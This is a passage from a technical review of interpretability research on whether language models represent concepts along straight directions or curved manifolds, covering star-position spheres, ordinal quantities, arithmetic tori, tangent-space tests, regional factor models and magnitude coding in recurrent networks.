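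In six of the models, R² peaked at 0.65 to 0.85 and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The sphere's surface has two dimensions but spans three directions, and it would be the first curved feature of more than one dimension found in a language model.

A flat star chart puts some neighbouring stars at opposite edges, because right ascension, the celestial equivalent of longitude, jumps from 360 degrees to 0. Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distances between activations as a weighted sum of squared distances along each coordinate. Right ascension got a weight of zero or less, while the sphere's own coordinates got clearly positive weights. They also ruled out a three-dimensional map, because an object's distance from the centre of the sphere had no consistent relation to its distance from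 Earth.

Leaving out one object is a fairly easy test, though. When Betelgeuse is left out, Orion is still there, and a prompt about what lies nearby may lead the model towards the same next word for both. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a harder test, as Gurnee and Tegmark found with countries. The sphere could also come from word statistics, a possibility Berdnikov and Liokumovich raise themselves. If the similarity between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the leading waves on a sphere, after the constant, are its three coordinates, just as the leading waves on a circle are a sine and a cosine.

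The study included no interventions, so the sphere's role is unknown. The sphere disappeared from the first eight components when the prompts were about other subjects, such as a star's temperature. The one model without a clear sphere, gpt-oss-120b, still placed over 70% of the stars and other objects to within one degree when asked for coordinates, so a model can give accurate coordinates without a sphere of this kind.

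### Brackets, tables and arithmetic

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compares the representations of several ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The researchers averaged the activations for each value of a quantity, then counted how many principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance among those averages.

| Quantity | Values | Components needed | Best probe score on new text |
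|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 1 | Accuracy 0.53–0.57 |
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 1 | Accuracy 0.98–1.00 |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 1–3 | Accuracy 0.94–0.95 |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | 1–4 | Accuracy 0.75–0.82 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 |

Brackets and columns are the weakest evidence for curvature, although the paper describes them as the cleanest one-dimensional manifolds. If one component holds over 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line. The bracket averages may not even change gradually with depth. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 is clearly different. A single feature for being outside all brackets would produce much the same pattern. The size of a number needs the most dimensions, but its averages follow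 no clear order.

To test the subspaces, the researchers replaced a token's position along the three main components with that of a token with a different value. For table columns in Gemma 2 2B, this reduced a probe's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.18, while swapping along three random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the information is concentrated in the main components, but the researchers point out that it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on them.

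Arithmetic has been studied most systematically. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied 108 concepts involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and partial products. They compared how well different shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, explained the activations of GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the winner was either a torus or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value.

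Kumar and colleagues then tested whether each shape belonged to the concept itself or came from a related one. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21. If the model represents the 21 on a curve, averaging the activations by last digit will also give a pattern, even if the model has no separate feature for the last digit. They therefore removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again, for 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing. They counted a shape as the concept's own only if the evidence for it grew stronger, and only 19% passed. The rule is strict and depends on which related concepts one lists. Still, an estimate of how common curves are would count many of the same curves several times if it included every concept with a curved plot.

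Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations passed all four tests, which included whether a probe could decode the concept and whether changing the shape's directions changed the output. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen2.5 7B compares numbers mostly through linear representations, although it also represents numbers in a curved arrangement.

### Concepts without a known order

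Nearly everything on this list is a number, a position or a point in a cycle, so the list provides little evidence about concepts that nobody knows how to put in order, such as danger.

Straight axes work reasonably well for some everyday concepts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, each from the average difference between ten pairs of opposites. They projected 360 words onto each axis in two Llama models and compared the results with people's ratings. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Steering a word along one axis also changed how the model rated it on others, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. As with release years, a good fit to a straight axis doesn't rule out a curve. But qualities such as softness are matters of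 degree, so there is less reason to expect a separate direction for each value.

A search without labels avoids the problem of choosing concepts in advance. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained an autoencoder whose features are quadratic. Instead of the dot product w·x, each feature computes

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where the v's are orthogonal directions and the λ's are weights. A feature can therefore respond to position within a plane or a larger subspace, and the number of sizeable λ's indicates how many dimensions it uses. In one layer of Qwen 3.5, most features used very few dimensions, and five were enough to describe most of them well. Dooms and colleagues conclude that much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes.

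These counts depend heavily on the method. The autoencoder limited each feature to a small number of directions, and when Dooms and colleagues removed that limit, most features used nearly all the dimensions available. A feature with several dimensions also isn't necessarily a curve. Some of the features they found were clusters of related tokens, such as the parts of "U.S.", and others had two different uses of a word on opposite sides.

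### Projecting an activation onto its own tangent space

Mackey and colleagues proposed a measure that needs neither a list of concepts nor a dictionary. It uses the tangent space, the flat space of directions in which a point can move while staying on a surface. If a feature is a single direction a, its activations are ra for different intensities r. Changing r moves the activation along a, so the tangent space is the line through a, which contains the activation itself. If the activations instead lie on a circle around the origin, the tangent direction at (cos θ, sin θ) is (−sin θ, cos θ). The dot product of the two is zero, so the activation is at right angles to its tangent space.

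One can then split any activation h into its projection onto the tangent space and a remainder, called the normal part. Suppose h = 2a + p, where a is a single direction whose intensity varies and p is a point on a circle in a plane orthogonal to a. The tangent space contains a and the direction along the circle, so the projection is 2a and the normal part is p. Here the split separates the straight feature from the curved one without one having to know what either represents.

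Mackey and colleagues checked this on a small network with 16-dimensional activations and two tasks: adding two numbers mod 53 (keeping the remainder after division by 53) and rebuilding a list of eight numbers, only two of which were non-zero. The network used two circles for the addition, which took up four dimensions, while the list took up eight. When the researchers kept only the tangent projection, the network still rebuilt the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. When they kept only the normal part, it added perfectly but did badly on the list.

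This network was an easy case because its features fit into 12 of the 16 dimensions without superposition and its circles were nearly perfect. It also had few inputs, which made the tangent space easy to estimate. For language models, the researchers took the 128 tokens nearest to each input token in the embedding layer, then estimated the tangent space by using derivatives to calculate how moving towards those tokens would change a later activation.

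They applied the method to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. To measure what each part contained, they used the J-lens, a linear map from an activation to a ranking of tokens, based on the layer's average effect on the final layer. If a question has an unstated intermediate answer, for example, that answer should rank near the top. The table gives the typical rank of the expected token over six sets of such tasks, where lower is better.

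| Model | Whole activation | Tangent projection | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

On average, the tangent projection gave better ranks than the whole activation, as if it had removed noise. For intermediate results in arithmetic, however, the normal part did better than the whole activation in OLMo, and in LLaMA the whole activation did better than either part. Mackey and colleagues conclude that most of the interpretable content is in linear components, but that curved ones matter for some tasks.

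The tangent space estimate is a concern, however. The 128 tokens nearest to "Tuesday" probably include the other days. On a circle, the differences between Tuesday and its two neighbours span the whole plane, which also contains Tuesday. An estimate that includes both differences would therefore count a curved feature as linear. Mackey and colleagues' check in the small network used much smaller neighbourhoods, so it wouldn't have revealed this problem. They also estimated the tangent space directly from nearby activations. In OLMo, this estimate and the original overlapped hardly more than random subspaces would, so at least one of them must be poor.

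### Cones pass the test

Even with perfect estimates, the method has a more basic problem. It treats curved features as having a fixed intensity, but in the account of Modell and colleagues each value's direction comes with an intensity that can vary. If φ(z) is the direction for the value z and r is the intensity, the activation is

h = rφ(z)

and the feature forms a cone. Changing r moves the activation along φ(z), so φ(z) belongs to the tangent space, and so does h. This is true of any curve whatever its shape. It also carries over to sums, because if every feature can vary in intensity, each term lies in the tangent space and so does their total. The test then assigns the whole activation to the linear part even if every feature in it is curved.

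The test can also fail in the other direction, as the table shows.

| Feature | Activations | Lies in its own tangent space |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction, varying intensity | ra | Yes |
| Single direction, always at full intensity when present | a | No |
| Straight number line that misses the origin | u + zv | Only partly |
| Circle, fixed intensity | φ(z) | No |
| Circle, varying intensity | rφ(z) | Yes |

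In the second row, the feature contributes the same vector whenever it is present, so its activations don't vary in any direction. In the third row, the tangent direction is v, so if u is orthogonal to v, all of u is in the normal part even though nothing is curved.

The test therefore separates features that vary in intensity from features that don't, but it can't distinguish single directions from families of directions indexed by value. Both pass because, under Olah's condition, intensity acts as scaling. Mackey and colleagues warn that the projection is only a heuristic and may miss some curved features, but the features it misses include everything that fits the rival account most closely. Either account would predict the results for the three language models. The exception for arithmetic also makes sense on this reading, since there is little reason for a number in a sum to be more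 or less strongly present.

The problem could not have shown up in the small network, because both of its numbers were always present at full strength. One could repeat the check with each number's input multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1. If the network encoded that factor as the radius of its circles, the tangent projection should preserve the addition as well as the list.

There is some evidence that cones are common in language models. The weekdays in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B seem to vary in intensity in this way. Dooms and colleagues list lines and cones as the simplest pattern among their features, and give a feature for particular years as one example.

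A better measure would track how the tangent space turns from one point to another. If a few single directions are active, the tangent space is the subspace they span, whatever their intensities. On a cone over a bent curve, the tangent space turns as the value changes. For example, if the direction for the angle θ is proportional to (cos θ, sin θ, 1), the tangent space is the plane perpendicular to (cos θ, sin θ, −1), so it rotates with θ. This measure would still miss a flat circle around the origin with varying intensity, because such a circle fills its plane, as do two single directions that allow negative intensities. But the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B bend out of their planes, so the measure should detect them.

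### Regions with their own directions

Another approach gives up on directions that apply everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions, each with a centre μ and ten directions of its own, which form the columns of a matrix W. An activation in a region is approximately

x ≈ μ + Wz

where z lists its ten coordinates around the centre. The method, a mixture of factor analysers, learns the regions and their directions together. A curved surface then becomes a patchwork of flat pieces, much as a set of local maps covers the Earth.

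They trained such models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", with directions that separated sports leagues from government bodies. Others covered a broad subject such as films, with directions for different genres. Most regions in Llama were broad even with 32,000 of them, while in Gemma most became narrow as the number of regions grew. Any figure for how much of a model is curved could also differ between models.

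Larger concepts spread over several regions. Shafran and colleagues compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. One group of neighbouring regions covered emotions such as happiness and surprise. These regions could be flat patches covering a curved surface of emotions, but separate clusters for separate emotions would give the same result. The number of directions per region can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers set it to ten for every region.

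The regions help identify what a model relies on. One benchmark tests how well a method locates the part of an activation that determines, for instance, which continent the model assigns to a city. In Gemma, the region method scored 85.7 on continents, compared with 71.7 for SAE features, and did just as well using only the centres. In another task, which tracks the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced the score from 80 to 39. So some information depends on which region an activation is in, and some on where it lies within the region.

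Fel and colleagues' artificial tests showed that assigning each activation to one region works badly when several features are active at once. Local regions can describe a bend without a formula for it, but they lose the additivity that Olah considered most important.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Another case fits neither single directions nor directions indexed by value. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Such a network reads one symbol at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector. There were 30 possible symbols, so giving each symbol a separate direction for each position would require 270 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions.

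These networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared, and stored its position in the size of its vector. If the size fell tenfold with each position, for example, the sequence "b, a, c" would become

h = b + 0.1a + 0.01c

The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and removes the corresponding term, which leaves 0.1a as the largest, and so on. Lengthening the vector for a would move the symbol earlier in the sequence instead of making it more strongly present. The contributions still add up, so Olah's first condition holds, but the second fails.

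Csordás and colleagues tested for magnitude coding by trying to change one symbol in a stored sequence. In networks with 64 dimensions, they looked for a separate subspace for each position, but swapping its contents never worked. Swapping subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 1% of the time. Subtracting the old symbol's vector and adding the new one's, both scaled for the position, worked 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 dimensions, swapping separate subspaces worked every time, so these networks didn't need magnitude coding. But the scaled edit also worked 94% of the time there. Its success alone therefore doesn't prove magnitude coding, and the case for it in the small networks also depends on the failure of the subspace swaps.

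Csordás and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that language models could develop similar codes, because these models also store far more features than they have dimensions. Rescaling activations to a standard length wouldn't prevent this, because it preserves the ratios between the terms. However, the code works only if the network reads the symbols back in a fixed order and removes each one as it goes. A language model can use attention to look back at any earlier token, so packing a whole sequence into one vector is less useful.
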